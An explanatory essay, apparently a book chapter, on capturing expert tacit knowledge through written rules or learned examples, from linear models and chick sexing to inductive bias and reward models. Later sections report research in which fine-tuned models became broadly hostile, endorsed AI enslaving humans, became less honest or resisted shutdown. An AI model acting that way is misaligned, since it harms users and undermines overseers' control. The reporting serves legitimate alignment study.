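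The second set of rules came from a program that searched records of a few hundred plants, already diagnosed by pathologists, for combinations of features that distinguish each disease. Some of the rules look odd. For example, one of the program's two descriptions of purple seed stain doesn't mention the color purple, but requires normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size.

On 340 test cases, the pathologists' rules put the right disease first 71.8 per cent of the time, compared with 97.6 per cent for the rules derived from examples. But the pathologists' rules included the right disease somewhere on the list in 96.9 per cent of cases, and their lists were only slightly longer, averaging 2.9 diseases against 2.6. The pathologists had evidently stated most of what mattered, but they were worse at saying how to choose between the last two or three candidates.

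Nobody seems to have repeated the result independently. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passes on a note by Marion Edwards, who tried to check the result but couldn't reproduce the scores of the pathologists' rules, even for simple ones. Her data were not the original set and contained errors, so her failure to reproduce the scores doesn't refute Michalski and Chilausky. She also noticed that, for one leaf disease, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the rule the program learned from examples required normal or low rainfall. One of her two data files agreed with the pathologists and the other with the program. The program's rule may reflect the weather of a particular season rather than a real sign of the disease.

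Even if we accept the scores, they don't show that the pathologists' skill couldn't be put into words. The better rules were also written rules that anyone could read. A program derived them from the pathologists' diagnoses, although the pathologists couldn't state them. The program also depended on people who knew which 41 features were worth recording.

### Formulas that beat the judges they copy

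The soybean program learned from diagnoses that were presumably mostly right. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) asked what happens when the experts are often wrong. He used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. Each psychologist had used 11 personality-test scores per patient to classify 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic, in the terms of the time. Hospitals had diagnosed the patients separately, using fuller information.

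For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a fixed weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the hospitals' diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The formulas only roughly approximated the psychologists' judgments, but their average correlation was slightly higher, at 0.31.

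A little algebra explains how this can happen. Let *R* be the correlation between a judge's ratings and the formula's copy of them. Then:

judge's accuracy = *R* × formula's accuracy + √(1 − *R*²) × accuracy of the remainder

The remainder is everything in the judge's ratings that the formula misses. It includes any subtle pattern the judge sees in the scores as a whole, but also slips, tiredness and changes of mind. If *R* is 0.8, Goldberg's averages give 0.28 = 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.6 × the remainder's accuracy, so the remainder has a correlation of only about 0.05 with the right diagnosis. That correlation would have to exceed 0.10 for the judge to beat the formula. Whatever these psychologists saw beyond a weighted sum raised their accuracy less than their inconsistency lowered it.

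Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even the judges' weights hardly mattered. He chose weights at random, keeping only whether each score should raise or lower the prediction, and got an average correlation of 0.30 on the same patients. Equal weights gave 0.34. A formula fitted to the hospitals' diagnoses did much better, at 0.46.

Dawes found a similar pattern in admissions to graduate study at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. A formula that copied the committee reached 0.25, and one that weighted its inputs equally reached 0.48. The comparison included only students the committee had admitted, which makes its ratings look less useful than they were. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that the committee had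 a feel for applicants that no formula could match.

The expertise that remains is in knowing which facts to collect and whether each one counts for or against a conclusion, and experts can usually state this. Clancey and Cooper's test of MYCIN fits this well, because rounding the experts' numbers rarely changed the treatment. The soybean results fit it less well, because how the features were combined made a large difference. Picking one disease out of many is harder than placing a patient on a single scale, and the features that matter for one soybean disease may be irrelevant to another.

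Meehl had described the main exception in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data, and nobody can list every similar event in advance, which was also Dreyfus's complaint about rules. A formula fitted to the judge's past decisions has the same gap, because none of those cases involved a broken leg. A language model is better equipped to handle such an event, since its training text describes broken legs in other contexts.

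Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who could see a formula's answer and depart from it generally did no better than the formula. The clinicians treated too many cases as exceptions, which is a reason not to overrule a formula whenever a case feels special.

### Chick sexers and bricklayers

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch, before spending money on feed. The only visible difference is in a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the chick's rear opening. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy and look at each for about half a second. Horsey reports in *The art of chicken sexing* (2002) that they often say they have no idea how they decide, which makes them a popular example of tacit knowledge.

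Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sorted some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They asked him to circle the important area on a set of photographs that Biederman had puzzled over, on and off, for almost two decades. Once the researchers knew where to look, they saw that the bump in that area is usually rounded outwards in males, while in females it is flat or curves inwards. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some other professionals had already been calling males "round" and females "pointy".

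The researchers then put this on one illustrated page that took about a minute to read. They used 18 photographs to test 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks, and gave the page to about half of them before a second test. Those who read it improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct, while the others went from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience got 72 per cent on the same photographs.

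The photographs tested only part of the professionals' job, and they came from articles about rare and difficult types. Professionals also press on a live chick to see how the bump changes shape, which they can't do with a photograph. Opening the chick without hurting it takes practice too, and Biederman and Shiffrar say that people who had read their page would be unlikely to match professionals with real birds. Even so, the page seems to have taught the cues that professionals use. The correlation between how difficult novices and professionals found each photograph rose from 0.21 before the novices read the page to 0.82 afterwards.

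None of the professionals could recall seeing such a diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked them, and estimated that it took them two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of that time learning rare types, which a page about the common shape doesn't cover. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types would speed up this learning, but they didn't test one.

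This is the best counterexample here to the idea that nobody could describe what an expert sees, although Carlson, who knew where to look, needed someone else to describe it. It also counts against the idea that a description wouldn't help a novice, at least with the visual part of the job.

The Dutch company Monumental had a similar experience with bricklayers, according to La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana*. When it asked them how they worked, so that it could build bricklaying robots, they tended to say that they had always done it that way. Hours of video showed that they vibrate their hand slightly while pressing a brick into the mortar. This pushes mortar into the brick's pores and strengthens the bond, so the company had its robots do the same. Looking at finished walls would not have revealed the movement. Forsythe would have expected observation to work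 where interviews failed, but once someone had noticed the movement, it could be described in a sentence.

### Advice for tutors

Language models can now do some of this noticing. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the tutoring excerpts that Wang and colleagues had collected, each with a novice's reply and an experienced teacher's, and asked it to write out how expert teachers decide what to say. They then compared its guide with the three-step scheme that Wang and colleagues had developed from their work with teachers.

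They recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, showed them one guide or none, and had each person reply to five pupils' mistakes. After exclusions, between 85 and 99 people remained in each group. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap is the teacher's average score minus the novice's for the same mistake:

| Guidance for novices | Gap to teachers | 95% interval |
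|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
| Scheme from teachers' interviews | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| GPT-4o's guide, without the excerpts | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from the excerpts | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

Novices using the guide based on the excerpts scored about as well as the teachers, though the intervals are too wide to prove that they were equal. The difference of 0.517 between this guide and the teachers' scheme is unlikely to be due to chance. The excerpts also mattered, since GPT-4o's guide without them did no better than the scheme.

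GPT-4o scored the replies, so the scores may be unreliable. To check them, Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to score 40 replies and found a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's scores. Agreement was good for caring, at 0.79, but only moderate for usefulness, at 0.54. xAI's Grok gave similar results to GPT-4o. Cho and colleagues did not measure whether pupils learned anything.

About four-fifths of the new guide's advantage over the teachers' scheme came from caring, where the difference was 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance. Replies written with the guide scored higher on caring because the second of its eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and the last is to end with encouragement. In the teachers' scheme, encouraging the pupil is one of about ten strategies to choose from. About 60 per cent of the replies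 from novices with the new guide began with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

Cho and colleagues take the result as support for Polanyi, but teachers can presumably say "acknowledge the pupil's effort". Their scheme was for classifying replies, so it isn't the best advice they could have written for a beginner. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using various guides. One was a set of general tips, written by people in the ordinary way, from a college's web page for tutors, called "Positive Ways of Correcting Students". These tips did as well overall as the guide from the excerpts, scoring slightly better on caring and 0.4 points worse on usefulness.

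The difference in usefulness is therefore better evidence that the model found something in the teachers' replies that general advice leaves out. The experiment also shows that a model can turn a set of examples into short, readable advice. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed at this, and its guides did worse than the teachers' scheme.

### Investors and journal editors

The investment firm Bridgewater compared the two methods because it wanted a model that could sort through news, research and e-mails for anything that matters to an investment, as its analysts do. The Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor reports in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* that general-purpose models got this right about 50 per cent of the time, better prompts didn't work, and a model trained with the help of Bridgewater's experts reached about 85 per cent.

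Bridgewater's own paper, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, reports that better prompts improved accuracy. Accuracy was 50 per cent when prompts merely stated the task and rose to the mid-70s when experts wrote fuller instructions. The best prompted model reached 78.2 per cent, and the trained model reached 84.7 per cent. The experts' instructions therefore accounted for roughly 25 of the 35 points gained between the basic prompts and the trained model. The trained model made about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best prompted model.

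One of the experts' suggestions was to replace the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" with "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant". An article about a small company's first sale of shares, for example, is relevant to finance but doesn't interest a firm that bets on whole economies. The new labels improved the models' sorting. The experts already knew the distinction and could state it once they saw what the models got wrong, much as Digital's engineers could when XCON made a mistake.

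The remaining improvement needed examples, and the choice of examples mattered. Bridgewater first bought labels from people who weren't investors, and models trained on them did poorly. It then had its own experts recheck the cases where a trained model disagreed with the bought labels. The training method also mattered. Thinking Machines, which supplied the training software, reports in its version, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, that a first attempt with a standard method reached 73.5 per cent, less than the best prompted model had achieved. The comparison is between the results of two engineering efforts, and more work on either could change the gap.

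Both companies stood to gain sales or prestige from good results, and neither says how many documents were in the test. Several of the six tasks need little taste, including two that consist of finding where the standard text at the end of a document or e-mail begins. "Accuracy" also means agreement with Bridgewater's investors and doesn't measure whether the articles they found interesting made money.

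In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) report a much larger gap. They reduced recent management papers to short pitches containing only the question and the theory, then asked models and people which of four journal tiers had published each one. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Eleven leading models given instructions derived from experts averaged 31.1 per cent. Forty-eight editors and editorial board members took part, and their majority vote was right for 41.6 per cent of the pitches where it wasn't tied. A small model trained on 4,479 earlier pitches and their journal tiers reached 59.2 per cent.

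The small model had an advantage over the editors because it had trained on exactly this question. Gong and colleagues also removed the methods and results, which editors normally see and which affect a paper's tier along with its idea. The model may partly have learned which topics and phrases are typical of each tier. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy and don't claim that it measures quality.

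The model in the experiment learned from the outcomes of thousands of decisions by many people, rather than by copying any expert's judgement. This was probably the better approach, because the people who rated the pitches agreed with one another hardly more than by chance. Editors may have a real private sense of what makes a good idea, but in this test it would have been a poor basis for a model.

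### Support agents and the labour market

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, a language model trained further on the company's conversations, suggested replies as the agents typed. Its developers had marked which conversations went well and which agents performed best, so that the suggestions would favour what those agents say.

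Agents with the assistant solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Weaker agents also began to write more like strong ones, and some of the improvement lasted during software outages, when there were no suggestions to copy.

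This suggests that the assistant passed on part of what the best agents do, and that people learned it. But no group received the best agents' own written advice, so we can't tell whether a good manual would have done the same. Some of the benefit may have come from better English or from finding technical information faster.

Companies can learn this way only from behaviour they can record. La Nación describes a survey by Li and others in which American workers thought they knew a great deal about their organisations that nobody had written down, and could hide much of it from their employers. In an experiment, people who had watched a video about how their data could train AI were less willing to sell that data.

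David Autor (2014) brought Polanyi into labour economics in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He argued that computers had replaced routine work such as bookkeeping because people could state its rules, while work that relies on judgement or physical flexibility resisted automation because nobody could. Learning from examples weakens that barrier, but recent evidence on jobs is hard to interpret. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. They had suggested earlier that AI replaces the codified knowledge young people bring from college more easily than the tacit knowledge older workers gain on the job. A rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic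 and stopped when interest rates rose in 2022, which hurts newcomers first. Comparing jobs within the same firms removes some of this effect, but programmers are both highly exposed to AI and among the workers those firms over-hired, so the figures don't yet show that tacit knowledge protects anyone.

### When intuition deserves copying

Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good quick judgements. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is worth trusting under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Confidence doesn't make an expert's intuition trustworthy, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

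Chick sexers meet both conditions. The shape of the bump predicts the sex, colleagues can cut open a doubtful bird and check at once, and one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. The psychologists in Goldberg's study had weak cues, and clinicians often don't find out whether they were right. An admissions committee never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. In cases like these, it makes more sense to train a model on actual outcomes, if they were recorded, than on the experts' judgments. In Dawes's figures, the formula fitted to real diagnoses scored 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the copied judge.

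Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, so the skill looked tacit. Researchers then asked them about particular babies instead of about their method, and put most of the skill into words as a list of signs. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

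The same is true of the chick sexers' visual cue and the bricklayers' vibrating hand. In each case the experts described their method poorly, but someone who watched them or asked better questions could write down a good part of it. By contrast, the judgment that clinicians and admissions committees added to a simple sum may well have been impossible to put into words, but it had little value, and a model that reproduced it faithfully would have been worse.

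That leaves rather few skills in these tests that only examples could convey. One candidate is the skill behind Bridgewater's last six or seven points. Another is the chick sexer's touch, although none of these models was trained on it. The extra usefulness of the tutors' guide doesn't qualify, because the guide consists of eight written steps. Even Bridgewater's result shows only that its experts' instructions did worse than its trained model. Nobody has reported studying that model's decisions to see whether they would yield better instructions.

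## Why examples also depend on unstated judgement

Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each number is double the one before, but 15 also fits. The formula (*n*³ − 3*n*² + 8*n*)/6 gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 when *n* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 15 when *n* is 5. These are also the largest numbers of pieces that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 straight cuts can make from a cake, so 15 is a natural answer. Less natural answers are easy to make up. If we add (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) to the formula, the first four numbers stay the same, because one of the brackets is zero each time, and the fifth becomes 39.

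A longer list would rule out some of these formulas, but infinitely many would always remain. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that several rules fit the examples but give different answers for the next case. The same problem arises when a network learns from examples. Suppose it trains on the reply of the teacher who said "Ah, almost!" and counted down from 15 to 9. That reply fits the rules "encourage pupils who are close", "demonstrate subtraction" and "give away the answer whenever a pupil's message ends in a question mark".

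### Wittgenstein's pupil

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he says he went on in the same way. She can point to his earlier work, but it also fits the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". She can tell him always to add 2, but he may think he is already doing that. Any further explanation would be more words, which he could also misunderstand. A written rule, like a list of examples, therefore doesn't by itself determine how to continue.

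Wittgenstein thought that people usually follow a rule without interpreting it, because their training and shared ways of reacting lead them to continue in the same way. He didn't conclude that nobody knows what comes after 1,000. Philosophers still argue about whether people's agreement makes 1,002 the correct answer or only explains why they seldom disagree about it. On either view, the teacher relies on something she hasn't stated when she expects the pupil to continue as she would.

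The problem also arises for computers. A computer runs a program without interpreting it, but what it does may not be what anyone intended. A computer that stores each number in 8 bits and keeps adding 2 will count 250, 252, 254, 0, because it can't store anything above 255. Its wiring determines what it does next, but a person has to judge whether that still counts as adding 2.

### What counts as the same type

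Dreyfus and Dreyfus raised this problem for neural networks in their 1988 essay. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligent network must generalise. If it has learned to give certain inputs a certain output, it should give the same output to new inputs of the same type.
2. The examples don't settle what counts as the same type. When a network gives an unexpected answer, we can say that it failed to generalise, or that it was using a different definition of the type all along.
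3. Designers therefore decide in advance which generalisations are acceptable and try to build a network that can find only those. With enough examples, just one of them will fit.
4. Such a network generalises only on the designer's terms. That is fine for a toy problem, but in real life the reasonable generalisation depends on the context, and the designer has ruled some out beforehand.
5. A network that learned humanlike generalisations from its own experience would have to share our sense of what is appropriate. It would therefore need our needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body.

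The brothers mention the sequences in intelligence tests, which have more than one possible answer. People mostly agree on the answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.

AlexNet is an example of designers deciding what a network should treat as similar. In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that people see symmetrical objects as similar because of their bodies, and would call a device stupid if it consistently put mirror images in different classes. AlexNet had no body, so its designers supplied this similarity by training it on mirrored photographs. They had to know when mirroring leaves the correct label unchanged, since a mirrored b is a d.

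The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if our sense of what is appropriate comes from our needs and bodies, something else might acquire it another way. People born blind often know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and they must have learned this from other people.

### Tanks, teachers and rewards

Dreyfus's 1992 introduction, to which his brother contributed, illustrates the problem with a story about the US army. Researchers trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs of the same forest without. It did well even on photographs from the first set that it hadn't trained on, but it failed on a new set. In the first set, the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had apparently learned to detect shadows.

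This probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a nearly identical passage from another 1992 text that introduces the story as a "legend". But there are real cases. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, identifying the hospital helped with the diagnosis. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that works in training and on similar tests but fails elsewhere.

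Dreyfus also argued that when people train a network on correct answers, whoever decides which examples are good is "furnishing the intelligence". The network can't detect when what it learned no longer applies, so a person has to notice and supply new examples, which isn't always possible. He suggested that after the 1973 oil crisis, even the trainer might not have known the new right answers.

Dreyfus was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives only a signal of how good or bad each one was. A device could learn the shortest route across a city by trying streets and recording distances. A backgammon program had already reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Dreyfus saw two main obstacles. In a situation it has never met, the system must generalise from similar ones, so it again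 needs a way to judge what counts as similar. The programmer must also write the rule that determines the reward. That rule is obvious in a game or a route-finding problem, but nobody has a formula for how satisfying each possible action in a person's life would be. Dreyfus thought people don't need one because they sense this directly through their desires and emotions.

AlphaZero later overcame the first obstacle in chess, since it plays well in positions it has never seen. Because of the rules of the game, it did not face the second.

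### Where inductive bias comes from

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples. Every learner needs some to choose between 16, 15 and 39. In a neural network, part of it comes from the architecture, such as AlexNet's use of the same small detectors all over the image. Another part comes from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

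A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows what the optimiser contributes. The network multiplies one input by *a* and the other by *b*, then adds the results. It has one training example, in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. Any weights that add to 2 fit perfectly, including 1 and 1, or 100 and −98. If both weights start at 0, they always have the same gradient, so each step raises them equally and training ends at 1 and 1. For new inputs of 1 and 0, the trained network outputs 1.

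Now suppose the weights start at 0 and 5. Training lowers both by 1.5, to −1.5 and 3.5. The network again fits its example perfectly, but its answer to the new case is −1.5. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described the same difficulty in large networks and called it underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in random details such as their starting weights. The networks did equally well on ordinary tests but differed noticeably on harder ones, such as medical images from a type of camera not in the training data.

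Pretraining is the most important source of inductive bias in current systems, because a language model's later training starts from weights that already predict people's writing well. People tend to write in similar ways about things they consider similar, so a model that predicts their words has to pick up many of these similarities.

Some experiments deliberately use examples that fit more than one rule. If every positive review in a prompt also contains a particular word, a model could sort the next review by sentiment or by that word. According to *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that GPT models systematically prefer sentiment to such markers, as most readers would. GPT-3 also favoured functions in which one number rises with the other, though examples in the prompt could change this preference.

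Models have more trouble favouring the simplest explanation, which is what leads people to choose 16. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tests whether they find the simplest hypothesis that explains a set of observations. On the more complex problems, eight worked examples of similar complexity helped, but eight very simple ones made no significant difference, even though they showed the same kinds of reasoning. Models have improved at reasoning since then, so the result may not hold for current ones.

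### Ambiguous examples

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave language models a problem much like the one about 1, 2, 4, 8. Their prompt contains three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence will answer 4. They tested copies of OLMo3-32B that its developers saved at different points in pretraining. The model got 81 per cent of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and about 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

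The model's scores on common tests hardly changed during pretraining. The researchers also gave it about a hundred facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, it identified him about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on questions such as who his doctor was varied between 20 and 95 per cent from one saved copy to the next. Larger models generalised better than smaller ones, but they too kept switching on harder tasks.

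Wen and colleagues chose tempting problems and tested models that had not yet been through the later stages of training, so users of a finished product may see much less of this. Even so, a model can lose a humanlike generalisation and regain it without any sign of the change in its usual test scores.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the documents a model trains on first can change what it infers from ambiguous examples. They had GLM-4.5-Air choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. One copy first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples of the same kind, in which following the charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same ship. In test cases where the two differed,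 the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that such preparation is brittle. But the first copy's change is also a reasonable inference, since profit explains all 8,192 of its examples and the charter explains only 8,028. A human apprentice might have dismissed the other 164 as mistakes, and developers would often want a model to do the same, because large collections of examples usually contain some.

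Describing a rule also worked less well than demonstrating it. In another test, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Sometimes a model generalises much further than its trainers intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, whereas the original model gave none. For example,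 it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50 per cent.

The examples fit the rule "write insecure code", but they also fit "behave as a malicious person would". In a comparison group, the users asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. The model trained on these examples did not turn hostile, although the code was the same. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as its content.

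This doesn't fit the Dreyfus brothers' picture of a network that generalises only on its designer's terms. Nobody at OpenAI had specified malice as an acceptable generalisation. The model grouped sabotage with other things a malicious person might do, which people would understand even though the trainers hadn't wanted it.

Some evidence suggests that the grouping existed before the extra training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions in a model's internal numbers through which four unrelated kinds of bad training data all act. Blocking these directions during training reduced hostile answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Strengthening them in a model without the bad training produced hostile answers at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict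 a model's answers to particular questions after such training from its internal activity on the same questions beforehand.

Pretraining is a likely source, though not a dependable one. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, but when Wen and colleagues trained different copies saved during pretraining on the same insecure code, some became more hostile and others slightly safer. Superficial features such as the format of a question also matter. Betley and colleagues trained a model on number sequences, many with unpleasant associations, such as 666. It gave more hostile answers when the questions had the same format as the training examples, whereas a malicious person's hostility would hardly depend on format.

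If models shared our sense of similarity completely, their generalisations would rarely surprise us. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list several surprises from earlier research. Training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century, and a dataset about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. They then built a program to search for more cases and found 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but encourage behaviour such as resisting shutdown. They showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time.

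The program looked for surprising cases, so the 63 per cent doesn't measure how well researchers can predict the effects of ordinary training data. Some effects may also be small, since a dataset could qualify if only three answers showed the behaviour. The language model's better score may mean that models share associations that people don't notice, or just that it read the examples more thoroughly.

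### Human similarity without a human body

Dreyfus ended his 1992 introduction with a dilemma for AI researchers, who could either try to write down everything people understand by being human or build a learner with enough human concerns and structure to generalise as people do. He thought the second was at least as unlikely to succeed as the first. He did not consider a learner that could learn from human writing what counts as similar, as language models do. The model in the insecure-code experiment could distinguish sabotage from a lesson about security, even though neither posed a threat to it.

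The brothers' conclusion that a network needs a humanlike body is therefore wrong for much of what people do with words. It holds up better for the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) finds that models rate concepts similarly to people on most dimensions but do far worse on sensory ones. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) also finds a large gap for sensory experience and action, and humanlike results for other features. However, *The Grounding Gap* also identifies features inside the models that track the sensory dimensions, so the models may have learned more from text than their ratings show.

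The brothers' point that examples don't settle what counts as the same type still holds. A developer who collects examples can't list every generalisation they don't want, because most of them would never occur to anyone. They have to rely on the model to generalise from the examples as intended, as a teacher relies on a pupil. Pretraining often makes this reliance reasonable, which is why a few thousand examples can be enough. When the model generalises in an unwanted way, the developer can add examples that rule it out, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

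## How expert judgement becomes a training signal

A tutor who reads a model's reply to the pupil who said 99 might find it kind but vague, or suspect that the pupil will just guess again. A training program can use her opinion only after someone has turned it into a number that the program can raise or lower. Developers do this in several ways, each of which preserves different parts of her opinion.

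### Labels and demonstrations

The simplest way to turn expert judgement into a training signal is to have experts sort cases into categories. A developer writes the list of categories and annotation guidelines that explain how to apply them, including in awkward cases. An expert then gives each case one label. The network is trained on the labels but never receives the guidelines. The loss treats the chosen label as 1 and every other category as 0, as with AlexNet's leopard, so a pathologist who hesitated over a biopsy for ten minutes contributes the same 1 as a colleague who was sure at once.

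Experts often disagree about labels even when they have written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites earlier research in which pathologists reached 75.3 per cent agreement on breast biopsies, but only 48 per cent on borderline cases of atypia, or abnormal cells. In trials of DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis, clinicians' agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

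The categories may also fit badly. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, describe projects in which annotators of fiction must pick a character's traits from a list of 20 to 30 labels, such as "scheming" and "doormat", and a paragraph's purpose from a list of nine. An annotator who has a more accurate description must leave it out or break the rules. Zou and Xu rely on interviews and practitioners' accounts, and they are promoting their own method, so we can't tell from their paper how common the problem is.

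An expert can avoid the list by doing the task herself. OpenAI began this way with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to predict those answers for about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The loss is the same as for the tutor's next word, so it doesn't reflect any reply that the writer considered and rejected. Agreement between experts is also hard to measure, because two good tutors almost never write the same sentence.

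### Comparisons

Choosing between two replies is usually quicker than writing one. In the next stage of InstructGPT's training, the model wrote the replies and the contractors ranked between four and nine of them at a time. Ranking nine replies settles 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to give a numerical score to another model's outputs. The scores relate to people's choices as follows:

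P(A over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB)

Here rA and rB are the scores of replies A and B, and sigmoid(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If 73 per cent of labellers prefer A, the scores that fit best differ by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0.

The score difference of 1.0 doesn't show why people preferred A. They may have found it kinder, more accurate or simply longer. The difference would be the same if everyone thought A was slightly better but some chose B by mistake, or if 73 per cent cared most about accuracy and 27 per cent about tone.

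The formula also assumes that replies can be ranked from worst to best. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer A to B, and 73 per cent prefer B to C. The score differences add up to about 2.0, so the formula predicts that 88 per cent will prefer A to C. If most people prefer C to A, perhaps because comparing the two draws their attention to a different quality, no three scores can fit all three results. Scores have meaning only relative to each other, since adding 10 to every reply's score changes none of the probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' own example answers had an average score of 0.

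Besides ranking replies, the contractors rated their overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply made something up or gave harmful advice. The reward model's loss uses none of these answers. In the last stage, the language model wrote new replies, and the training program adjusted the language model's weights to raise the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

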